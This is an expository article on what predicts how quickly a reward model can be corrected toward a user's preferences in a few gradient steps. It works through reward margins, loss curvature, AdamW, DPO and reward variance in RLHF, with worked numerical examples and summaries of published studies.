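# Flatness and reward margin as predictors of how fast a model can be corrected by a few gradient steps

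## Correcting a model with a few gradient steps

A reward model is a neural network that reads a question and a candidate answer and returns one number, the reward. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people have compared, then use its scores to steer a language model towards the answers people like. But people like different answers. If the question is whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, one reader wants to hear that it is a fruit and comes in bunches, while another wants to hear that the plant is a herbaceous perennial. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) used this question as one of their test prompts in *Personalized Soups*. They trained language models towards opposite tastes, and one pair was answers an elementary school student could easily follow and answers only a PhD student in the field could understand.

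Suppose a reward model scores the expert answer higher on most questions, but its user prefers the elementary one. The user labels some pairs of answers, and ten small updates, each computed from a few of those labels, then have to reverse the model's ranking, including on questions the user never labelled. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) simulated such users in *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity*. For one group that preferred elementary answers, the starting model ranked about 20% of the test pairs correctly, and ten updates raised this to above 90%. Ten updates were not enough when the starting point was a language model with no prior training on preferences. Accuracy across the simulated users then averaged about 50%, which is no better than chance.

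A short run of corrective training starts from a set of parameter values called the *initialization*. Some initializations need far fewer updates than others, and the question is which measurable properties predict this difference before corrective training begins.

### Parameters, loss and gradient steps

A neural network turns its input into an output by arithmetic that involves millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write θ for the whole list. Training changes θ so as to lower the *loss*, a number that is large when the model's outputs disagree with the training examples and small when they agree. The *gradient*, g, is a list as long as θ. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises when that one parameter rises slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way in the opposite direction:

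θ ← θ − η·g

Here η, the learning rate, sets how far the step goes.

A model with a single parameter θ illustrates this. Let the loss be (θ − 3)², which is lowest at θ = 3, and start at θ = 0 with η = 0.1. The gradient there is −6, so the first step moves θ to 0.6. At 0.6 the gradient is −4.8, so the second step is shorter and ends at 1.08. After ten steps, θ is about 2.68. *Curvature* is how fast the gradient changes as θ moves.

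With real data, each step usually computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples. Kim and colleagues used batches of 16, so ten steps draw on 160 labelled pairs. A *local step* is one such update on a single user's data.

Few people now train language models with plain gradient descent. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) proposed a method that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If a parameter's gradient keeps its sign and size from step to step, the ratio is close to plus or minus one, and the parameter moves by about η. Multiplying every gradient by 100 doesn't change the step, because the factor cancels. If the gradient keeps switching sign, the ratio is near zero and the parameter hardly moves. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares three methods over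 30 steps in a worked example where the loss is steep in one direction and shallow in the other. Plain gradient descent oscillates in the steep direction and makes little progress in the shallow one. Adam rescales each direction separately and ends with the lowest loss.

Kim and colleagues used AdamW, a variant of Adam that is the default in many current frameworks, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW, which adds a separate operation that shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. With the customary decay weight of 0.01 and Kim and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00001, this shrinks the parameters by only about one part in a million over ten steps, so it hardly matters in a run that short.

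The cap on movement matters much more. At that learning rate, ten steps can move any one parameter by roughly 0.0001, however large its gradient, so they will not produce a correction that requires the parameters to move further. An argument about correction speed that holds for plain gradient descent may not hold for AdamW, because the two take different steps from the same gradient.

Kim and colleagues also restricted which parameters could change, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation). This method freezes the model's weight matrices, adds to some of them a product BA of two thin matrices, and trains only A and B (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). At rank 8, which Kim and colleagues used, a frozen 1,000 by 1,000 matrix gets 16,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. B starts at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. Any later values of A and B can be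 the starting point for another round of training.

### Reward margins and the pairwise loss

A comparison consists of a prompt, the response the user preferred and the one they rejected. The *reward margin*, m, is the reward the model gives the preferred response minus the reward it gives the rejected one. The model ranks the pair as the user does if m is positive, and Kim and colleagues count the pair as wrong if m is zero or negative. Pairs with a margin of zero form the *decision boundary*.

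To turn margins into a loss, the standard approach assumes that the probability of a user preferring the first response depends only on the difference in reward. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, write as

probability = σ(m), where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The function σ, the sigmoid, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable is the same as minimizing the average of

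loss = −log σ(m)

over all labelled pairs, with the natural logarithm. Some values show the scale:

| Reward margin m | Probability σ(m) | Loss −log σ(m) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 10.0 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| +2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| +10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The margin is therefore the log-odds the model assigns to the preferred response. A margin of +2 means odds of about 7 to 1, and +10 means about 22,000 to 1. The size of the margin measures how strongly the model favors one response over the other, and the sign shows whether the user agrees with that ranking. For two users with opposite tastes, the preferred and rejected responses are swapped, so a margin of +10 for one is −10 for the other. A model that closely fits the users who prefer expert answers is confidently wrong on the same pairs for everyone in the elementary group.

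Im and Li use "reward margin" in a second sense. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their margin measures how far training has shifted the model's relative probabilities for the two responses in a pair, so it starts at zero for every pair. The margin of a separate reward model has no fixed starting value and can be large before the first local step.

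Im and Li's analysis helps explain why training on some questions changes the ranking on others, which the opening case took for granted. They analyze answers one token long (a token is a word or a piece of one), with the prompt's internal representation held fixed and only the final layer in training. Each training pair changes the margin of an unseen pair, and the change is the product of three factors. The first is σ(−m) for the training pair, which is close to 1 while the model has that pair badly wrong and close to 0 once the model has it safely right. The second is how much the two pairs require the same change in output. The third is the similarity between the model's internal representations of the two prompts. So a user's labels on bananas can change the ranking of answers on tax law, provided the network already represents both cases as a choice between a simple answer and a learned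 one. Otherwise, the labels mostly affect how it ranks answers about bananas. The derivation covers a much simpler case than a full reward model, but it gives a reason why a starting point that ranks pairs badly may still contain most of what a user needs.

### How to measure correction speed

Let accᵗ be the model's accuracy on the user's held-out test pairs after t local steps, so acc⁰ is its accuracy before any correction and acc¹⁰ its accuracy after ten steps. Kim and colleagues define correction speed as how high accᵗ gets for a small, fixed t. One could also count the steps needed to reach a target accuracy, such as 90%. Either measure can be interpreted only alongside the optimizer, learning rate and batch size, since a step at one learning rate isn't comparable to a step at ten times that rate.

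Overall accuracy mixes two things that are better kept apart, so Kim and colleagues split the test pairs by what the initialization does with them. The *correction set* holds the pairs it gets wrong and the *retention set* those it gets right. After t steps, the correction rate is the share of the first set that the model now ranks correctly, and the retention rate is the share of the second that it still ranks correctly. For a single user the three quantities fit together exactly:

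accᵗ = (1 − acc⁰) × correction rate + acc⁰ × retention rate

Suppose a user has 50 test pairs, of which the initialization ranks 10 correctly. Ten gradient steps correct 37 of the 40 wrong rankings and keep 9 of the 10 right ones. The correction rate is 92.5%, the retention rate is 90%, and accuracy rises from 20% to 92%. Reversing every ranking would correct all 40 wrong pairs and spoil all 10 right ones, which would raise accuracy to 80% without learning anything about the individual pairs. A model that never changes has perfect retention and corrects nothing, but if it starts at 90% accuracy, it still has 90% after ten steps.

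A model's initial accuracy can be a poor guide to how fast it can be corrected. *Improving Federated Learning Personalization via Model Agnostic Meta Learning* (2019) made this point for federated learning, in which many users' devices jointly train a shared model while each keeps its own data. Shared models with similar initial accuracy differed widely in how well they adapted to individual users, and training only for the shared model's accuracy tended to make it adapt worse. Accuracy before any update is the easiest thing to measure, but using it to choose between two starting models can lead to the wrong choice.

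The speed of correction also differs from the accuracy a model eventually reaches. Given enough steps and data, a slow starting point may reach the same accuracy as a fast one. In one of Kim and colleagues' comparisons, two initializations were about two percentage points apart after ten steps and level after 80. They describe the advantage of the better one as "faster adaptation rather than a better final optimum". Much of learning theory is of limited help here because, as Im and Li point out, it typically deals with models whose loss is already close to the lowest possible value, whereas people who fine-tune language models often stop after a limited number of steps.

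When training runs on the user's own device, each step uses that device's computing power, so Kim and colleagues treat the number of local steps as something to keep low. Labels can be even scarcer than steps. A person who has compared 160 pairs of answers has already done a fair amount of work, and further passes over the same pairs increase the risk that the model memorizes them. Fallah, Mokhtari and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Personalized Federated Learning*, therefore made quick adaptation the aim of the shared training. Their method looks for an initialization that each user can adapt quickly to local data, which need not be the model that performs best for everybody before adaptation.

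### The claim

Kim and colleagues propose that an initialization needs fewer local steps when the loss around it has low curvature and its reward margins on the user's pairs are small.

Low curvature helps correction because the gradient stays nearly the same after a step, so successive steps move in roughly the same direction and add up. A small margin helps because a wrongly ranked pair needs only a small change for its margin to cross zero. A pair at −20 may need ten times as large a change as a pair at −2. However, a model with margins near zero hardly favors either member of a pair, and may do no better than chance before correction.

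Flatness and small reward margins are separate properties, though they can occur together. The margin measures how far a pair must move to be ranked correctly, while curvature affects how reliable the gradient remains along the way. A model could be in a flat region but misrank pairs by large margins, or be close to the decision boundary in a region where the gradient changes quickly. If the flattest initialization in an experiment also has the smallest margins, its speed alone cannot show whether flatness, small margins, or both were responsible.

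The study that reports flatness and reward margin together with correction rates dates only from August 2026. The claim that these measures predict how fast a model can be corrected therefore rests as much on reasoning about gradients and margins as on measurements, and both need testing.

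## How the starting margin sets the number of steps

Each gradient step on a wrongly ranked pair raises its margin a little. The number of steps needed to correct the ranking depends on how far below zero the margin starts and how much each step raises it.

### A single pair

The loss −log σ(m) changes with the margin at the rate −σ(−m), so by the chain rule

gradient of the loss = −σ(−m) · ∇m

where ∇m lists how fast the margin rises as each parameter rises. The direction of the step comes from ∇m. The factor σ(−m) is a weight: nearly 1 for a confidently wrong pair, 0.5 for an undecided one and nearly 0 for a confidently right one. The model's most confident mistakes therefore pull hardest.

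A plain gradient step changes the parameters by ησ(−m)∇m. This raises the margin by about ηGσ(−m), where G = ‖∇m‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ∇m. G measures how sensitive the margin is to the parameters. If G stays constant and the step number t counts as continuous, the margin follows

dm/dt = ηGσ(−m) = ηG / (1 + e^m)

Moving the terms in m to one side gives (1 + e^m) dm = ηG dt. Integrating from a starting margin m₀ below zero up to the decision boundary gives

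steps to the boundary ≈ (|m₀| + 1 − e^(−|m₀|)) / (ηG)

The term |m₀| is the pair's starting distance from the boundary. The rest of the expression never exceeds 1, and it accounts for the weight falling from nearly 1 to 0.5 as the pair approaches the boundary.

Two of the starting points that Kim and colleagues tested had average margins of −2.34 and −27.02 on the pairs they got wrong. With ηG = 0.5, an arbitrary value chosen for illustration, the formula gives:

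| Starting margin | Steps to the boundary |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8 |
| −2.34 | 6.5 |
| −5 | 12 |
| −10 | 22 |
| −27.02 | 56 |

Adding up the steps one at a time gives nearly the same answer. The pair that starts at −2.34 crosses zero on step 7, and the pair that starts at −27.02 crosses on step 56. At this rate, ten steps can correct a pair that starts at about −4 but not one that starts much lower.

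A confidently wrong model is slow to correct because its margin has further to go, not because its gradient is weak. The pair that starts at −27.02 has almost the largest possible weight for nearly the whole way to the boundary. Weak gradients slow progress once the margin is positive. In this example, going from −5 to 0 takes 12 steps, while going from 0 to +5 takes about 305.

AdamW changes the number of steps because its rescaling cancels any weight that multiplies every entry of the gradient equally, which removes the slowdown near the boundary. For one pair with a constant ∇m, each step moves every parameter by about η and raises the margin by about η times the sum of the absolute entries of ∇m, so the number of steps is proportional to |m₀|. If each step adds 0.5 to the margin, the pair at −2.34 needs about 5 steps and the pair at −27.02 needs about 54.

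AdamW's rescaling of the gradient also removes most of the slowdown after the margin passes zero. Under plain gradient descent with ηG fixed at 0.5, raising a pair's margin from 0 to +27.9 would take more than a trillion steps. Yet one of Kim and colleagues' models reached an average margin of +27.9 on the test pairs it ranked correctly after 200 rounds of 30 AdamW steps, or 6,000 steps in total. The rescaling is a likely reason, although G can also change a great deal over a run that long.

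### Many pairs at once

A user's labels cover many pairs, and a step on all of them changes each margin through all the others. With N training pairs, the margin of pair i changes in one step by about

Δmᵢ ≈ (η/N) · Σⱼ σ(−mⱼ) ⟨∇mᵢ, ∇mⱼ⟩

The inner product ⟨∇mᵢ, ∇mⱼ⟩ is positive if the parameter changes that raise one margin also raise the other. If it is negative, correcting pair j lowers pair i's margin. If it is zero, the two pairs don't affect each other. The same sum applies when pair i is a test pair that the user never labelled, but the sum then has no term for pair i itself, so the change in its margin depends entirely on the labelled pairs.

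Suppose a batch has 16 wrong pairs, all with a margin of −2.34 and the same G. If their gradients are identical, the batch behaves like a single pair and needs 6.5 steps at ηG = 0.5. If the gradients are orthogonal, each pair is moved only by its own sixteenth of the step, so the batch needs about 104 steps. If the inner product between any two gradients is half of G, it needs about 12. Two starting points with identical margins can differ by a factor of 16 in correction speed, depending on how similar the gradients of their training pairs are.

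A pair that the model already ranks correctly, with a margin of +10, has almost no weight in the sum, so it does little to counteract steps on the wrong pairs if they lower its margin. Its weight becomes substantial only when its margin is close to zero. AdamW doesn't change this, because it cancels only a factor common to the whole gradient and leaves the relative weights of the pairs unchanged.

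Im and Li derived a version of this sum for DPO in which the inner product is the overlap between the two pairs' answer tokens multiplied by the similarity between the model's representations of their prompts. The overlap is 2 if both pairs have the same preferred token and the same rejected token, and 0 if they have no token in common. The formula implies that it is −2 if the preferred and rejected tokens are swapped, as they are for two users with opposite tastes.

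Im and Li then modelled a dataset as a set of concepts, such as personality traits, each with one cluster of prompts that express it and another of prompts that express its opposite. They proved that, with enough examples in sufficiently tight clusters, all the training margins very probably become positive within a time proportional to the number of concepts. At that time, every margin lies between about 0.03 and 1.1. The upper limit is log 3, where the weight is 0.25. Until then, the weights therefore stay at or above half their starting value, and the margins grow at a fairly steady rate.

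Im and Li also bounded the error on new examples from the same distribution. The simplified bound, 2KQ²e^(−Q^(1/4)/6) for K concepts with Q examples per cluster, is hard to apply to real datasets because, even for a single concept, it falls below 1 only when each cluster has more than five billion examples. The theory is more useful for the direction of its predictions, which they tested by fine-tuning all the parameters of Llama-2-7B. The model had to answer whether it would make statements that either fit or contradicted a persona such as "risk-averse". They trained on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. With more personas, the margins grew more slowly on both training and test statements, and so did accuracy.

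This supports the account of how pairs interact. It doesn't test the effect of the starting margin, because every DPO margin starts at zero.

### Why DPO gives a different count

Because the margin in DPO starts at zero, σ(−m) reflects how far training has already moved a pair, regardless of how the model ranked it at the start, whereas in a reward model it reflects how wrong the current ranking is. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) includes a derivation of the DPO weight in which every pair starts at exactly 0.5.

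Suppose a language model initially favours the rejected response by 8, in the units of the DPO margin. After training reduces this gap by 4, the model still favours the rejected response by 4, but the pair's weight in the gradient has dropped to 0.018. A reward model with a margin of −4 would give the pair a weight of 0.98. Under plain gradient descent with constant G, DPO needs about (d + e^d − 1)/(ηG) steps to reverse an initial gap d, so the number of steps grows exponentially with d. At ηG = 0.5, a gap of 2.34 takes about 23 steps, compared with 6.5 for the reward model. The step formula for reward models therefore doesn't apply to DPO.

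DPO also leaves open how the margin grows. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, showed that one step widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the two responses by an amount proportional to

‖∇log π_w‖² − 2⟨∇log π_w, ∇log π_l⟩ + ‖∇log π_l‖²

where π_w and π_l are the probabilities of the preferred and the rejected response. This plays the part of G. The more alike the two gradients are, the smaller it gets, and in a simplified setting Yuan and colleagues proved that responses with more tokens in common have more similar gradients. Two answers that differ in a single word may therefore take many steps to separate, even from a margin near zero.

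If the gradients are similar enough, the two probabilities also move together. Yuan and colleagues found that, on a dataset of Reddit summaries, both probabilities tended to rise in Mistral 7B and fall in Llama-3 8B, while the margin grew in both models. This would be harmless in a reward model, where only the difference matters. But a language model could learn to rank an unsafe response below a safe one and still become more likely to produce the unsafe one.

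### Margins in the data

Much of the recent work on reward margins is about choosing training pairs, where "margin" often means how much better one response is than the other according to a rating or a separate reward model. The starting margin instead measures how strongly the model favours one response before training begins. For example, a user might mildly prefer the elementary answer, which is a small margin in the data, while the starting model favours the expert answer by 27.

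The ordinary loss uses only which response was preferred, not by how much. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026), an empirical study of a DPO-style method, compared training sets in which the preferred response had to lead by a minimum of one to five points on a scoring rubric. Raising the minimum cut the data from 148,764 pairs to 1,815, but each pair's weight at the first update was still 0.5, regardless of its rubric gap.

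Earlier studies had found that training works better on pairs with large margins in the data, or on pairs with small margins in the model. These rules can conflict, because a pair may have both margins large or both small. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, combined them into a score called alignment potential:

alignment potential = |margin in the data| − |margin in the model|

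A pair scores high when its responses differ clearly in quality but the model hardly distinguishes them. Since the DPO margin is zero for every pair before training, Huang and colleagues measured the model's margin by average log-probability per token instead. They kept the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and compared the results with those from a random 40%. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers, the length-adjusted win rate with the selected pairs was 2.5 points higher for one of their two models and 6.2 points higher for the other. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the gains were 4.7 and 7.1 points.

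They also proved that always training on the pair with the largest gap between current and ideal margin takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The gap is calculated from signed margins, so it is large for a pair the model gets confidently wrong. In the proof, each response has its own adjustable number, so training on one pair affects another only if they share a response.

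The practical score, alignment potential, treats such pairs very differently because it drops the sign of each margin before subtracting. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reward model that labelled the data preferred an incorrect answer by 6.2, while the language model favoured the correct one by 5.5. The gap between the two margins is 11.7, almost seven times the dataset's average, so selecting pairs by this gap would have prioritised a bad label. The pair's alignment potential is only 0.7, below the average of about 1.3.

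Alignment potential would rank a pair with a starting margin of −27 near the bottom and discard it. That makes sense if a clash between model and label usually means the label is wrong. But when a user's taste is the opposite of the starting model's, training should correct the clash, and alignment potential would discard the examples that user most needs the model to learn from. It would work better for a user whose pairs start near zero.

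### Shifting the gradient towards wrong pairs

Other methods keep all the pairs and change their weights. A common way is to require the preferred response's reward, r_w, to exceed the other response's reward, r_l, by a target γ. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) writes this as the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l − γ), which gives a pair with margin m = r_w − r_l the weight σ(γ − m). *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) infers a target for each pair from annotators' comparisons of one preference with another.

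A fixed target margin γ adds little weight to the pairs that are most wrong. With γ = 2, the weight of a pair with a margin of −2 rises from 0.88 to 0.98, while that of a pair at +2 rises from 0.12 to 0.5. Most of the extra gradient goes to pairs that the model already ranks correctly. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2026) criticizes SimPO, a DPO variant with a fixed target, on these grounds, and also criticizes DPO for giving too little weight to pairs that remain misranked.

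Their own method computes a target for each pair from the current batch. If μ is the average margin in the batch and s the standard deviation, the target is zero unless

((μ − m)/s) · μ

is positive, in which case it increases exponentially with this quantity. When μ is positive, the target is zero for pairs above the average and grows as a pair falls further below it.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on RM-Bench, which measures how often a model ranks the better of two responses higher. Llama3-8B, fine-tuned first on instructions, averaged 58.6% with their method, 56.9% with SimPO and 54.6% with DPO. On the hard pairs, where the worse response has the better style, accuracy rose from 15.0% with DPO to 25.4% with their method, still far below chance. The evidence for each component is weaker. In Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama3-8B, dropping the zero target for well-ranked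 pairs raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 46.1% to 48.6% but lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.2 to 6.7.

The formula also assumes that the model ranks most pairs correctly. For a user whose pairs the starting model mostly misranks, μ would be negative. The expression is then positive for pairs above the average and negative for those below it, so the better-ranked pairs get a target and the worst-ranked ones don't. Even a corrected formula might help a reward model little if its margins are very negative, because the weights of those pairs are already close to 1. Deng and colleagues evaluated models after full training runs, so their results don't show whether reweighting helps within ten steps.

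### Comparing margins between models

Margins have no fixed scale. Doubling every reward a model gives leaves all its rankings the same but doubles every margin. It also quadruples G, because each entry of ∇m doubles. A margin of −2.34 becomes −4.68, and the formula's count falls from 6.5 steps to 2.8, so the model with the larger negative margin is faster to correct. Under AdamW, the distance and the change per step both double, so the count stays the same. The count depends on the size of the margin relative to how far a step can move it, so comparing raw margins is informative only if the models have similar sensitivity.

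The same problem arises in methods that set a target margin. *ξ-DPO* (2026) sets its target from the spread of reward gaps under the initial model, because datasets with a narrow spread need different targets from those with a wide spread. Setting the target too high on a narrow-spread dataset sharply reduced performance and led to repetitive text.

A small margin can also mean that the model has not learned to tell the two responses apart. A model that can tell simple answers from expert ones, but has no preference between them, needs only a few labels to learn which kind the user prefers. A model that can't tell them apart may also have margins near zero, but the gradients from different pairs have little in common, so a step on one pair barely helps with the others.

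Kim and colleagues' results suggest how much this matters. The language model with no preference training was still at chance after ten steps and reached only 58.05% accuracy after 80. A shared model trained on all the users' preferences also ranked about half the test pairs correctly at the start, but it reached 92.45% after ten steps. The two models may have started with different margins, since Kim and colleagues don't report margins for the untrained model and accuracy near 50% doesn't guarantee small ones. The untrained model was also at a disadvantage because its LoRA matrix B starts at zero, which makes the gradient of A zero at the first step, so only B is updated at that step.

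The starting margin alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. One can distinguish them by taking a trial step on some of the user's labels and checking whether the margins rise on the pairs left out of the step. Kim and colleagues' headroom score estimates that change in margin from gradients.

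## How curvature affects a short run of steps

The step counts for reward margins were calculated as if a pair's gradient ∇m stayed the same during correction. In a neural network, the gradient changes as the parameters move, so ten steps can achieve more or less than ten times what the first step did, and curvature determines how large that difference is.

### What one step guarantees

The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the parameters change by a small amount d, the gradient changes by about Hd. Let β be the largest curvature in any direction, at any point along the step. Then

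L(θ + d) ≤ L(θ) + ⟨g, d⟩ + (β/2)‖d‖²

The first two terms on the right give the loss if the gradient never changed. The third is the most that curvature can add. A plain gradient step has d = −ηg, and substituting this gives the *descent inequality*:

L(θ − ηg) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − ηβ/2)‖g‖²

The factor ‖g‖² means a step makes little progress where the gradient is small, however low the curvature. The bracket limits the step size. It is close to 1 when ηβ is small, falls to one half at η = 1/β and reaches zero at η = 2/β. For larger η, the inequality no longer rules out a rise in the loss. The guaranteed decrease in loss is largest at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖g‖²/(2β).

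In the earlier one-parameter example, the loss (θ − 3)² has curvature 2 everywhere, so the bound is exact. For one step from θ = 0 with η = 0.1, the bound gives 9 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 36 = 5.76, which is the loss at the new point, θ = 0.6.

### A loss with a steep and a shallow direction

Take two parameters and the loss ½(x² + 10y²), which has a curvature of 1 along x and 10 along y. The gradient is (x, 10y), so each step multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 − 10η. Starting from x = y = 1:

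| Learning rate | Parameter | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | x | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | y | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.15 | x | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | y | −0.50 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.001 |
| 0.25 | x | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 0.25 | y | −1.50 | 2.25 | −3.38 | 57.7 |

At η = 0.1, the steps in x all go in the same direction and add up, while y reaches its minimum in one step. At 0.15, y overshoots, but each overshoot is half the size of the one before. At 0.25, each overshoot is 1.5 times the size of the one before, and after ten steps the loss has risen from 5.5 to about 16,600, even though x is closer to its minimum than at either lower rate. The steep direction alone sets the limit on the learning rate, which is 2/β = 0.2.

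### Why low curvature alone does not give speed

The same example also gives a reason to doubt that flatness makes correction fast. At η = 0.1, the steep direction converged in one step, while the shallow one still had 35% of its distance left after ten. At any learning rate up to 1/β, the steeper of two directions converges faster. Dividing both curvatures by ten would make the loss flatter everywhere, but ten steps at the same learning rate would then leave 90% of the distance in x and 35% in y.

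Raising the learning rate tenfold as well would restore the original path. So uniform flatness slows convergence at a fixed learning rate and doesn't speed it up at a retuned one. Convergence depends on the *condition number* κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. At η = 1/β, each step removes a fraction 1/κ of the remaining distance in the shallowest direction, so ten steps leave 35% of it when κ = 10 and 90% when κ = 100. If all the curvatures were equal, one step would reach the minimum, however sharp it was.

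These comparisons start every loss at the same distance from its minimum. The result is different if every loss starts with the same gradient. For example, if a single parameter has a starting gradient of size 1 and η = 0.1, ten steps move it 0.1 when the curvature is 10, 0.65 when the curvature is 1, and 0.96 when the curvature is 0.1. At a curvature of 10, the minimum is so close that the parameter reaches it in one step, and the gradient is then zero. With lower curvature, the minimum is farther away and the gradient shrinks more slowly, so later steps still move the parameter.

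Correcting a reward model is closer to this second case. A wrongly ranked pair has to cross the decision boundary, which may be far away, and the loss −log σ(m) has no minimum at any finite margin. Low curvature then raises the largest safe learning rate and makes the effect of several steps more predictable from the first. If no direction curves downwards by more than β, one plain gradient step changes the gradient by at most a fraction ηβ of its length. At ηβ = 0.01, ten steps have roughly ten times the effect of one.

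Kim and colleagues used one learning rate for all their starting points, so their flattest initialization could benefit only from predictability. They also used AdamW, to which the descent inequality doesn't directly apply. AdamW's first step moves every parameter by about η in the direction that lowers the loss, and with P parameters the bound becomes

L(after) ≤ L(before) − η‖g‖₁ + η²βP/2

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute entries of the gradient. A smaller gradient reduces the progress term but leaves the curvature term unchanged. AdamW can therefore overshoot from a point where a plain gradient step would only have been short. On later steps, curvature slows AdamW mainly when it makes gradient entries change sign.

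### Three meanings of "flat"

Researchers use "flat" for three different situations, and only one of them makes correction fast.

The loss may have low curvature and a large gradient, like a long, even slope. The progress from each step then adds up, and the claim about correction speed depends on this combination.

The gradient itself may be small, as on a plateau. Curvature is often low there too, but the model hardly moves.

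The third meaning of flatness concerns the loss on the model's earlier training data. Moving the parameters by d from a minimum of this loss raises it by about ½dᵀH_old d, while the loss on new data changes by about ⟨g_new, d⟩. Research on forgetting studies the flatness of the old loss because a given movement does less harm to what the model already does when that loss is flat, but this flatness doesn't determine how fast the new loss falls.

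The same parameters can give a flat loss for one user and a steep loss for another. If a reward model strongly favours expert answers, its pairs have almost no weight in the gradient for a user who agrees and almost full weight for a user who prefers elementary answers. The second derivative of −log σ(m) is the same for both users, because it depends only on the size of the margin. Describing a model as "in a flat region" is therefore incomplete without specifying whose loss is flat. Kim and colleagues measured the flatness of the loss on each user's own labels, which is the relevant loss for correction.

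### A plateau in reinforcement learning from human feedback

The clearest evidence that a flat objective can be slow to optimize comes from the stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) that follows reward modelling. In this stage, a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training raises the average score, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

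Suppose a model can give only two answers, a good one that earns +1 and a bad one that earns −1, and it gives the good answer with probability p = 0.001. Under reinforcement learning, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the log-odds of the good answer is 2p(1 − p), or about 0.002. If a developer instead trained the same model on the good answer with the loss −log p, the gradient would have size 1 − p = 0.999, about 500 times larger.

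Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version. Let v be the *reward variance* for a prompt, meaning the variance of the reward over the answers the model would give. With rewards between −1 and 1 and no drift penalty, the gradient for that prompt satisfies

‖gradient‖ ≤ 6 · T · J · v^(1/3)

where T is the maximum answer length in tokens and J measures how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. The bound holds whether the average reward is high or low.

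The proof uses the fact that the probabilities of all answers sum to one. If every answer earned the same reward, shifting probability between them couldn't change the average reward, so the gradient would be zero. When rewards differ, the proof separates the answers whose reward is within a cutoff c of the average from the rest. The answers within the cutoff contribute at most 2TJc to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the others have a combined probability of at most v/c², and they contribute at most 4TJv/c². Setting c = v^(1/3) gives the bound.

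A gradient that starts small could still grow quickly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, ruled this out for training with exact gradients and very small steps. They showed that v, averaged over the training prompts, can grow at a rate of at most 24T²J²v^(4/3). Integrating this limits how large the variance can become by a given time, and therefore how far the parameters can have moved. That in turn limits the change in reward. Without a drift penalty, raising the average reward on any prompt by γ takes a time of at least

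(1 − e^(−γ/9)) / (8 · T² · J² · v₀^(1/3))

where v₀ is the average variance at the start. A strong drift penalty can make the numerator smaller, but the dependence on v₀ stays the same.

This minimum time applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score, regardless of how accurate the reward model is. The bound is loose, since cutting the variance a thousandfold raises the minimum time only tenfold. J is also the largest sensitivity reached during the run, so a network that became much more sensitive could escape the slowdown. Razin and colleagues acknowledge this and cite their experiments as evidence that it doesn't happen in practice.

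Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks answers, while variance depends on the gaps between its scores. A reward model could rank every answer correctly and still give nearly the same score to all the answers the language model is likely to write. Razin and colleagues proved, for a simplified language model with one adjustable number per answer, that training with such a reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. Training can be fast with a reward model that misranks almost every pair, if it scores one good answer far above the rest.

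They tested this in 2025 on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. A high-quality reward model stood in for the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its judgements, varying the share of training pairs that came from Pythia's own answers. They also made a sixth that preserved every ranking of the true reward but compressed the gaps between scores. After they put all the scores on a common scale, the results were:

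| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |

Training with a reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but compressed the gaps between their rewards raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, training with one of the imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward. After one epoch, variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the rise in the true reward.

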